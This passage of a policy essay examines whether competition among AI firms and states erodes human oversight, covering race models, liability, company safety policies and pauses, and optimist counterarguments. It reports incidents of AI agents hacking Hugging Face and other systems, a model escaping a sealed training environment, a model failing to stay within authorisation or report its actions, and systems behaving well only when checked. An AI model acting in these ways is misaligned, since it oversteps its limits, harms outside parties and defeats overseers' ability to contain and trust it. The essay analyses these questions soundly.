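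The comparison with breeding is persuasive as long as people can recognise obedience and want to pay for it. A breeder soon learns which dog bites, but a company may not notice that an AI system behaves well only when someone is checking. The claims manager's employer could also choose a perfectly obedient system and still dismiss her, because doing without her lowers the firm's costs and gives it an advantage. Boudry and Friederich's reply is therefore a stronger objection to the prediction of selfish AI than to premise 3, which requires only that firms gain by delegating.

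### Is capitalism the cause?

Private firms feel competitive pressure. Investors expect growth, a firm that loses money for long enough closes, and managers who refuse a cheaper method may lose their jobs. People could easily conclude from this that profit causes the pressure and that public ownership would remove it.

The nuclear arms race doesn't fit that view well, because neither side needed a profit motive to fear falling behind. The Soviet Union had no shareholders to satisfy, yet it competed with the United States to build larger warheads and put more of them on each missile. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) trace how this competition made both sides less secure until they negotiated limits.

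States may find such a race harder to escape than firms do. A government can impose the penalty above 2 that keeps both insurers honest, but no world government exists to impose one on the United States and China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that without a central authority, states build up their own strength because they can't count on anyone else to protect them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control if they thought they would otherwise fall behind a rival. A race between states would also encourage secrecy, which would make public debate and joint safety research harder.

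Fear of a rival can also restrain states. Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries to threaten to sabotage any project that might give one of them lasting dominance, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. If that worked, no state could gain much by racing alone. But each state would have to judge correctly how close its rivals were to such dominance, and a mistake could start the conflict the threat was meant to prevent.

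Militaries face a problem like the claims manager's. If 30 drones will reach a ship in two minutes and an officer needs 20 seconds to check each target, she can check only six. Her navy, whether it serves a democracy or a dictatorship, will be tempted to let the ship's system choose the targets, especially if an enemy already lets its own systems do so.

Military planners are moving toward a larger role for AI in command, though they still describe it mainly as help for commanders. Fujimoto and Benz discuss the American strategy for linking information and decisions across all the armed forces, in which AI would sort and analyse incoming information with growing speed and autonomy so that commanders could decide sooner. One of the strategy's five priorities is to include nuclear command and communications. Hendrycks and colleagues call careful use of AI in command increasingly essential to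 military strength. A commander who keeps the final decision but has only a minute to make it, and sees only what an AI system has selected, could easily end up approving everything.

Armed forces also have strong reasons to resist this, since they depend on obedience, and a weapon that attacks the wrong target can start a war. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which five language models played national leaders. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons. A later study of 12 models had similar results. A simulation doesn't show how an army would use AI, and those models are now old, but a general who had seen such results would want a person to approve any missile launch.

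Capitalism still shapes the race in AI. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies lead in AI. Fujimoto and Benz point out that companies weigh risks and rewards differently from governments and may undervalue national interests. Markets also attract more competitors and more money, and in models of the race both tend to speed it up. But if one country nationalised its AI companies, that would end only the contest among them, and its rivalry with other states might get worse. The underlying problem is competition without anyone who can enforce limits, and governments can regulate it most easily when it is commercial and within one country.

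### Would buyers and courts reward control?

The two insurers drop review because of the profits in the table. Many objections to premise 3 are in effect objections to those numbers. For example, companies buy software that works predictably and does what they tell it to. An insurer whose AI system wrongly refused thousands of claims would lose customers, so dropping review while its rival kept it might earn the insurer 2.5 instead of 5. It would then earn more by keeping review as long as its rival did.

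That change makes control possible but doesn't guarantee it. If its rival has dropped review, an insurer still earns 2 by dropping it too and only 1 by keeping it. Both keeping review and both dropping it are now stable outcomes, so the insurers may need only to trust each other to reach the better one. If customers also paid enough for careful service that an insurer could earn more than 2 as the only one keeping review, each insurer would keep it whatever its rival did.

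Boudry and Friederich draw on the history of aviation and nuclear energy to argue that even ruthless competition need not produce dangerous technology. But plane crashes are widely reported, while a customer comparing insurance prices can't see whether a person will read her claim, and she may not find out until she makes one. Buyers also want systems that obey the buyer. An insurer can be happy with a system it controls even if that system treats customers badly, and those customers can't put pressure on the system's maker by refusing to buy it, because they were never its buyers.

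Courts could protect some of those people by making firms pay for the harm they cause. Liability works like the penalty in the two-insurer game, except that someone has to prove the case. If claimants succeeded against one offender in twenty, the damages would have to be 40 to have the same average effect as a guaranteed penalty of 2. A firm worth 30 couldn't pay that. Raising damages beyond what a firm can pay adds no further deterrent, and a large enough disaster could do far more harm than any company could pay for.

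Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, worked out how much liability a firm should bear when it can either release an AI product now or test it first. Suppose a safe product earns the firm 10 and gives its customers a further benefit of 20, while an unsafe one does harm of 300. The firm receives a third of the total benefit, so its incentives match society's if it also pays for a third of the harm, or 100. If it had to pay all 300, it would hold back some products that were worth the risk.

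In their model, firms may still race even when liability is set correctly. The first firm to release its product gains a larger share of the market, so both may release early even though their combined profits would be higher if they both waited. This is a race to the bottom, in which each party cuts precautions because the others do or might. It is more likely when releasing first brings a large advantage and when the two firms' technologies are similar. Sometimes each firm rushes only because it expects the other to.

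Competition can also make firms too slow. At higher levels of risk in the same model, each firm may wait for the other to release its product first, to see whether it is safe. At still higher levels, neither firm releases early, with or without competition. The race to the bottom is therefore worst for products that are probably safe, though a rare failure could still be catastrophic. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw a product once it proves unsafe. If withdrawal were impossible, early release would be more dangerous than in their model.

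### Could owners keep control?

Even if AI did all the work in a company, people would still own the company. Like shareholders today, they could tell it what to pursue, take its profits and sell it if they disliked the results. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to turn capital into labour, since anyone with enough computer chips could run the equivalent of a skilled workforce. On that view, people could keep power as owners even after losing it as workers.

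The first difficulty is that owners would have to know what orders to give. A board that gets its figures, forecasts and list of options from the company's AI may approve them the way the claims manager approves claims. It could use a second AI system to check the first, but then it would depend on that one.

Competition also shrinks a cautious owner's share of wealth. Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes. One insists on human review in every company she owns and earns 7% a year, while the other leaves everything to AI and earns 10%. After 30 years the careful investor is more than seven times as rich as when she began, but her share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to about 30%. She could reasonably accept that. But the other investor could outbid her for anything in limited supply, such as land, chips or political influence, and over a long enough period cautious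 investors would own very little of the economy.

Ownership also depends on courts and police to enforce it. If a government no longer needed people's work or taxes, as in the theory of gradual disempowerment, it would have less reason to defend their property. And most people own too little to direct any company, so control by owners could mean control by a few thousand people. Pension funds, public investment funds or a wider distribution of shares could include more people, but would add another layer of managers between them and the decisions. Owning capital gives people a claim on what AI produces and a legal right to direct it, but they could lose the ability to use that right well long before they lose the claim.

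### Can careful firms pull others up?

In a race to the top, customers, staff or regulators reward the more careful competitor, and others copy it. A firm might attract engineers who refuse to work for a reckless employer, or show a regulator that a safeguard is affordable, prompting the regulator to require it of everyone. One firm's restraint can also directly ease the pressure on its rivals. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company credibly commits to caution, its competitors should respond by slowing down, and all of them can be better off.

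The race model of Armstrong and colleagues illustrates how this might work. With two teams, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster was 60%. If the leader publicly binds itself to complete safety before its rival chooses a safety level, the rival can win with a level just under 0.8, and it prefers that to letting the leader win. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster falls to just over 20%.

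Even a sincere promise does little if the leader can quietly abandon it later. Once the rival has settled on a safety level near 0.8, the leader could still win by cutting its own precautions very slightly. If the rival expects that, it will cut its precautions further, and the two are back in the original race.

Gan is less hopeful about restraint by one company. In his model, when one company slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize for winning is large compared with what each company keeps regardless of who wins. With two companies, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be more than 3 times what each company keeps, and with five, more than 15 times. Below those levels, rivals speed up. In his main scenario, a large slowdown by one of three companies makes the others slow down, but only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a rule that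 binds everyone.

A careful company that tries to take the lead can make the race more dangerous. Some people conclude that it should try, because a leader has more room to be safe. A larger lead does make the winner safer in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but a company in second place has to close the gap before it can open one. With enmity at 0.5 and a rival 0.2 ahead, a gain of 0.15 in capability would shrink the rival's lead to 0.05 and raise the chance of disaster from 60% to 90%. The company would need to gain more than 0.4 before the race became safer than if it had stayed behind.

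## What have AI companies and governments done under competitive pressure?

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic weakened some of their written promises, but they also stopped work or held back products several times without an order from a court or regulator. The weakened promises fit premise 3. If competition puts companies that keep control at a disadvantage, we would expect them to drop precautions that slow them down, especially when a rival is close behind. The pauses and held-back products fit the view that people solve problems as they arise, which implies that companies will slow down once their systems cause trouble.

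### Promises that gave way

Frontier AI companies publish policies on which safeguards a model needs before they release it or train it further. The companies write these policies themselves and can change them.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that its own safeguards can do less to reduce the risk once such a system is out. Before using the clause, OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change publicly and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully rise. It also promised to stay more careful than the rival.

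The reasoning makes sense for a single product. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, blocking the same help in another model does little good. But promising to stay more careful than a rival only keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful company. If OpenAI requires ten safeguards and a rival releases a similar system with four, OpenAI could drop to five. If every careful company had the same clause, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them. In August 2026, however, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework as part of a broader tightening of its standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

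Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that commitment. In an explanation quoted by PC Gamer, the company said that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer study how to make AI safe. Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

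The leader in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues behaves similarly, since it can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. Anthropic was in effect applying premise 3 to itself. Its explanation is good evidence that competition changed what the company was willing to promise, but much weaker evidence that pausing while others continued would make the world less safe, because a company that wants to keep going has a strong motive to believe that.

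Anthropic had already retreated from a smaller promise. In 2023 it committed to defining the fourth of its safety levels by the time it reached the third, including tests that would give early warning. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections of the third level, after its evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the policy then in force had general thresholds for the fourth level but no detailed warning tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed the system in October 2024. The episode mainly shows that a company can easily revise a voluntary promise before it has to keep it, and nothing in this account shows that Anthropic did so because of competition.

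### What the companies stood to lose

Even a short delay worries executives at a fast-growing company because it is expensive. Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning its current sales projected over a year, rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July, or about 7% a week, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. If all of that growth had depended on new models, releasing them six weeks late would have left sales about a third lower on any given date. The real loss would be smaller, because models already on sale also win customers.

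Amodei faced such a choice in February 2025, when safety staff warned him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, recounts that he delayed the model for nearly a week of tests and called the decision painful because of market pressure. The model proved less capable than the staff had feared, and Anthropic released it. The company therefore never had to decide what to do about a danger that would take six months to fix.

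By late 2026 the sums were much larger. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November in the largest stock-market debut on record. It raised about $81 billion (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*; UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026). OpenAI had postponed its own listing until 2027 and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

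Some large companies have resisted the pressure to lead. The chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are comfortable with others being at the frontier, as Siegler noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026). But both companies are big investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they profit from the race whichever of the two is ahead.

### The employees' letter

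In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that gathered 1,386 signatures. They warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and that society may need a way to buy time. But they wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Without calling for a pause, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capability grows so that safety work can keep up.

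The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours. Some of the people who complained about the pressure therefore also help decide how fast their companies develop AI. This fits the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which firms race even though they would prefer the prize not to exist. The pressure also gives executives a convenient excuse, since a company can't be blamed for not doing something that would require others to act too.

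The signatories disagreed about how much a company could do alone. In a comment beside the letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, thought pacing would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

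### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI began to slow down that same month, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and restored these uses only after checking them one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs and evaluations then went ahead under stricter controls. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, and some small experimental runs for longer, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

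On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. Its written framework then required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework constrained OpenAI in the middle of a race, although OpenAI itself judged when the safeguards were good enough.

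OpenAI began releasing the model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. A spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2026) said the release was delayed by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause and partly because the company took extra time over safety. Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails* that Altman said the release had taken longer than he had hoped.

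The new safeguards also take up computing power for as long as they run. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring its models used about 20% as much computing power as the work it was monitoring. A rival with the same computers and no monitoring could therefore do about 120 hours of that work for every 100 of OpenAI's. According to premise 3, careful companies will refuse to accept this kind of disadvantage, but OpenAI accepted it, at least for now.

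The second pause began on 20 September, after a model in training got out of an environment that OpenAI meant to seal off from the internet. OpenAI stopped training its frontier models and used teams of its own AI agents to look for other weaknesses. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to a company statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access and intends to continue until it has adequate safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The models practise on saved copies of web pages instead. OpenAI later wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but didn't give a figure.

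Also in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to a company statement quoted by Bloomberg. OpenAI still sold GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model of the same generation. In mid-November, days before Anthropic's listing, it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

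After delaying its next flagship by a few weeks, OpenAI released the new Astra, which was more capable than its predecessor and cheaper to use. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. It was also OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI, as InfoCity reported in *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The release brought OpenAI closer to automating its own research.

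OpenAI may have given up less than it seemed to by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because a better model was only weeks away. When progress is rapid, a company loses less by skipping a release, since it will soon have something better to sell, but it loses more by pausing training, because it misses a larger improvement each week.

Future delays may be more routine. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each stage, from training to use by the company's own staff to public release. OpenAI also now requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to proceed. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. The requirements are more predictable than an emergency pause, but OpenAI still decides whether its models pass.

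### Anthropic's pause and its six-week delay

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic claimed that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations. The training pause followed two incidents reported in late July, so it was probably already under way when Anthropic made its claim about guardrails.

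Anthropic made lasting changes as well. Nolan reports that it cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment. Since April, it had also been moving product engineers to security work, about 150 in all, when they could have been building things to sell.

On 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic would start pretraining its next frontier model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a huge collection of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He wanted stronger protection against theft of the model and better alignment before training began. Dozens of technical staff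 had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following. According to UA.News, smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the lost time. Amodei also said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

This is the hardest case for premise 3, because Anthropic wasn't responding to an accident and the six-week delay was long by the industry's standards. According to Mathur, Amodei pointed out that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic had been three months ahead, the delay would have used up almost half of its lead.

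Gan's model from the previous section suggests that this is surprising. In the model, a company racing against two others would accept a six-week delay only if it reduced the total hazard by about 0.11. Anthropic probably doesn't expect six weeks of safety work to reduce the hazard that much. It may face less pressure than Gan assumed, or expect other benefits, such as a better reputation or laws that would also bind its rivals. The delay may also set back its research by less than six weeks, since smaller experiments continue.

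Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a new model, it will not use the model for research meant to make AI more capable, though safety and security work can go ahead. This seems to slow research only slightly, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If Anthropic trained a new model every 13 weeks, and each made its researchers 20% more productive than the last, waiting for two of those weeks would reduce their output by less than 3%. The wait is useful mainly because it gives staff time to find a serious fault before the model helps build its successor.

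### Have companies copied one another's precautions?

Amodei has long argued that a careful company can get others to raise their standards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he uses hiring to do this. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Only those companies could confirm his account, and they have little reason to do so.

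AI companies have publicly copied some of each other's safety practices. Obsolete notes that other leading companies wrote safety policies after Anthropic published its first in 2023. After Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to giving independent evaluators access much like an employee's, Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do something similar. These practices can improve safety without slowing a company much, so we can't infer much from them about whether rivals would copy a practice that slowed them a lot. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training that summer, but each was responding to incidents involving its own models.

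Companies can also drop a policy after others have copied it. Anthropic dropped the pause pledge, one of the strongest parts of its policy, after others had followed its example. A temporary policy can still be useful if it shows legislators that a safeguard is practical, because they can then require it of companies that never volunteered.

### How governments responded

In his first essay on pacing, in September, Amodei called for democratic governments to help govern the speed of AI development and for the United States to seek agreement with China. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they supported the idea. The commentator Alberto reports that President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China called it a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back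 China's AI and protect American dominance.

The Chinese complaint has some basis. Amodei wanted cooperation with China on safety, but he also wanted the United States to keep its export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as asking China to slow down while the United States keeps its advantage. Amodei argues in his November essay against stopping altogether because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. So each side treats the other as a reason to continue, as the theory of races between states predicts.

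The US government took several steps that did not directly limit the speed of AI development. By August it was planning to vet frontier models before wide release, as Siegler noted. After Claude took unintended actions on several outside systems, including US government websites, the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*. It also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis without either country giving up any progress.

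On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding". However, it is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. It may still help if auditors publicly report problems that companies would rather keep quiet. But it does not solve the problem in the employees' letter, because a company that slows down has no assurance that its rivals will do the same.

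### How much did the companies give up?

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, and the first covered only part of its training. In Gan's main scenario, racing companies reach AI that surpasses human scientists more than four years sooner than would be in their joint interest. The exact figure depends heavily on his assumptions, but pausing for a few weeks would close very little of a gap of several years.

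Most of the pauses also followed incidents, which changed companies' incentives. A second attack like the one on Hugging Face could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and a hostile response from regulators, so even a company that cared only about profit might have stopped to fix its security. The pauses show that competition doesn't override every other concern, but they don't show that companies would make a similar sacrifice for a danger that hadn't yet embarrassed them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

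The companies may have had other motives too. Siegler mentions cynics who suspect that the companies wanted to hinder smaller competitors, cut their spending before going public, or hide a shortage of computing power. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking regulatory capture, in which a market leader shapes the rules to hold back its rivals. UA.News also reports the economist Alex Tabarrok's reply that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI is taking place in public. That makes Sacks's charge less convincing, though a company can want a law for the good of the world and also to hinder its competitors.

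If some of the pauses did serve the companies' interests, that isn't entirely bad for human control. A precaution that benefits the company is more likely to survive competition than one that depends on an executive's conscience, though it will last only as long as the benefit does.

### What outsiders can't see

The public record probably misses many precautions that were weakened or dropped, because a company that shortens a test from three weeks to one, unlike one that changes a published policy, may leave no evidence. Outsiders also can't tell how much a company gave up by pausing, because they don't know what it would otherwise have trained or whether it had enough free computers to do so.

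Incidents can also stay hidden for months. According to KTVU, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, but Google didn't disclose this until September, after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*.

The companies can't see much of one another's work either. OpenAI complained in November that it was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm gains little by stopping if its rival learns of it too late to respond. Rivals can also be late to learn that a firm has restarted. OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October, so for three weeks a rival that relied on public statements would have thought OpenAI was still paused.

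## Can human ingenuity keep people ahead?

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some of its work, looked for the cause and tightened its controls. People who trust in human ingenuity expect that AI will keep causing trouble, but that people will find out what went wrong each time and build better safeguards. Their best arguments come from economics, physics, AI research and the history of technology. These arguments rely on different assumptions, so each needs its own test.

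### Simon on scarcity

The economist Julian Simon argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that people are the most important resource in the long run. When copper runs short, its price rises, which makes it worth opening poorer mines, recycling scrap and inventing substitutes, such as glass fibre for telephone cables. Simon thought this process usually leaves people better off than if the shortage had never happened. A growing population causes more shortages, but it also includes more people who might end them.

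In 1980 Simon made a bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to exhaust the world's resources. Ehrlich picked five metals, and Simon bet that their inflation-adjusted prices would be lower ten years later. Simon won on all five, though he was somewhat lucky with the dates. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) found that Ehrlich would have won most ten-year bets of this kind over the previous century.

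Simon's mechanism needs a signal that reaches someone who can profit from responding to it. Some AI faults produce such a signal. If an insurer's AI system pays false claims, the insurer loses money and will pay for better oversight. But if the system treats customers unfairly in ways that save the insurer money, the signal doesn't reach anyone with the power to fix it. Gradual disempowerment could even produce a misleading signal, because wages rise before they collapse in the model by Kulveit and colleagues. Rich countries cleaned up much of their air even though dirty air had no price, but they did so largely through laws.

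### Deutsch on what people can understand

The physicist David Deutsch makes a more sweeping argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He reasons that if no law of nature forbids something, only a lack of knowledge can stop people from achieving it. People can create new explanations, and he sees no limit to what they can explain, just as a general-purpose computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. He concludes that every problem is soluble, including those that earlier solutions cause.

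On this view, AI can't surpass people the way people surpass chimpanzees. A machine might think faster and remember more, but people can add speed and memory by using computers. If Deutsch is right, people could in principle understand any AI decision, which challenges the version of premise 2 in which human control becomes empty.

It is a much weaker answer to the version in which control is possible but time-consuming. The claims manager could understand all her files, but she doesn't have time to read them. Similarly, AI might take a minute to produce an explanation that a person could understand after forty years of study, which is too long if she has to decide by Friday.

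Deutsch doesn't promise that people will solve their problems in time, and he discusses societies that failed to. He also thinks a machine able to explain things as humans do would be a person, and that keeping it under permanent control would be wrong. His optimism is about the growth of knowledge, which could continue after humans had lost control.

### Chollet on civilisation and the single machine

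The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that no machine will improve itself so quickly that humanity can't keep up. He pointed out that children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities, and that most of what people can do depends on language, books, tools and one another. He expected a whole civilisation to build the first superhuman AI over a long time, and thought that this AI would be no more able to build a better one by itself than a single person is. He added that science already improves its own tools, yet it progresses at a roughly steady rate because each advance runs into new bottlenecks.

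Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes a similar point by comparing a Stone Age genius with an average American. The genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while the American can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. A machine somewhat cleverer than one person shouldn't be able to do the work of 100,000 people by itself.

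The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The reply relies heavily on the example of the board game Go. Human knowledge of Go was the kind Chollet described, built up over many generations and stored in books, old games and teachers. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself and surpassed that knowledge in three days.

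Chollet had also cited a mathematical result known as the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence. MIRI replied with an example about predicting coin flips. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works for one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession instead learns from experience. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance that the next flip is heads at

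(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 151/227, or about 67%. If every possible sequence of flips were equally likely, even a thousand heads in a row would give no information about the next flip, and Laplace's rule would do no better than guessing. But a real coin that lands heads a thousand times in a row is almost certainly biased. Laplace's rule works for more real coins than the fixed rule does, and a person, who can also spot a pattern such as heads, tails, tails, does better still. Some methods are therefore more general than others, and the theorem doesn't prevent AI from being more general than people.

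MIRI's Go example is less decisive. A program can play millions of games of Go in a computer, where losing does no harm. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but learning to drive took them more than twenty years because they have to practise on real roads and developers can't let them crash. Chollet's argument is much stronger for work like driving or testing medicines than for work that a computer can simulate and score. Much of AI research can be simulated and scored this way, which weakens the optimists' case.

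METR's view that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress makes it hard to believe Chollet's claim that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. The need for computing power to run experiments is a more likely bottleneck, though METR saw no evidence that it would seriously slow Anthropic within a year.

A company can also run thousands of copies of an AI system, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had their own message board. Grace concedes that AI systems may well be better than people at absorbing humanity's shared knowledge and at coordinating with one another. As an example of poor human coordination, MIRI cites a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people on the internet, who had four masters advising them. The crowd chose its moves by voting, though, and civilisations do their best work in other ways. Still, if power comes from sharing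 knowledge rather than from individual brilliance, people could lose it once AI systems can share knowledge too.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more practical case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which brought little gain to factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric one. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners had rearranged factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, because new methods have to become products, people have to start using those products, and organisations then have to change.

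Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as estimating who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a tool that the health software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly copying the doctor's diagnosis.

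Slow adoption would give people time to find such faults and would let their work change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing how it does it, much as factory workers now run machines instead of doing the work by hand. They prefer audits, monitoring, limited access, actions that people can undo and systems that stop automatically when something goes wrong to having a person approve every action. They write that requiring such approval either turns the person into a rubber stamp or loses out to something less safe, which is very close to premises 2 and 3.

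They have kept to this view as AI has improved. In a talk that July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework would hold "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement. His team had tested models that three frontier companies released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks is useful, because a company can give it just those tasks. But an agent with a 30% chance of failing any given task would complete ten in a row less than 3% of the time.

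Narayanan also divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and taking responsibility for the result. Writing and debugging code made up perhaps a third of the work before AI. Even if AI did that third instantly, the whole job would go only one and a half times as fast, and people would still do the rest.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) points out that one disappointing model is no reason to adopt its thesis. By the same reasoning, one impressive model doesn't refute it. The thesis is about how society absorbs AI, which could stay the same even if AI became far better than it is today.

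But AI companies themselves don't adopt AI slowly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, although Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it. The attack didn't require organisations such as hospitals or insurers to reorganise first. Other companies can also adopt AI quickly when it fits their existing work. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, AI went from reviewing a minority of code changes to most of them in little more than two years.

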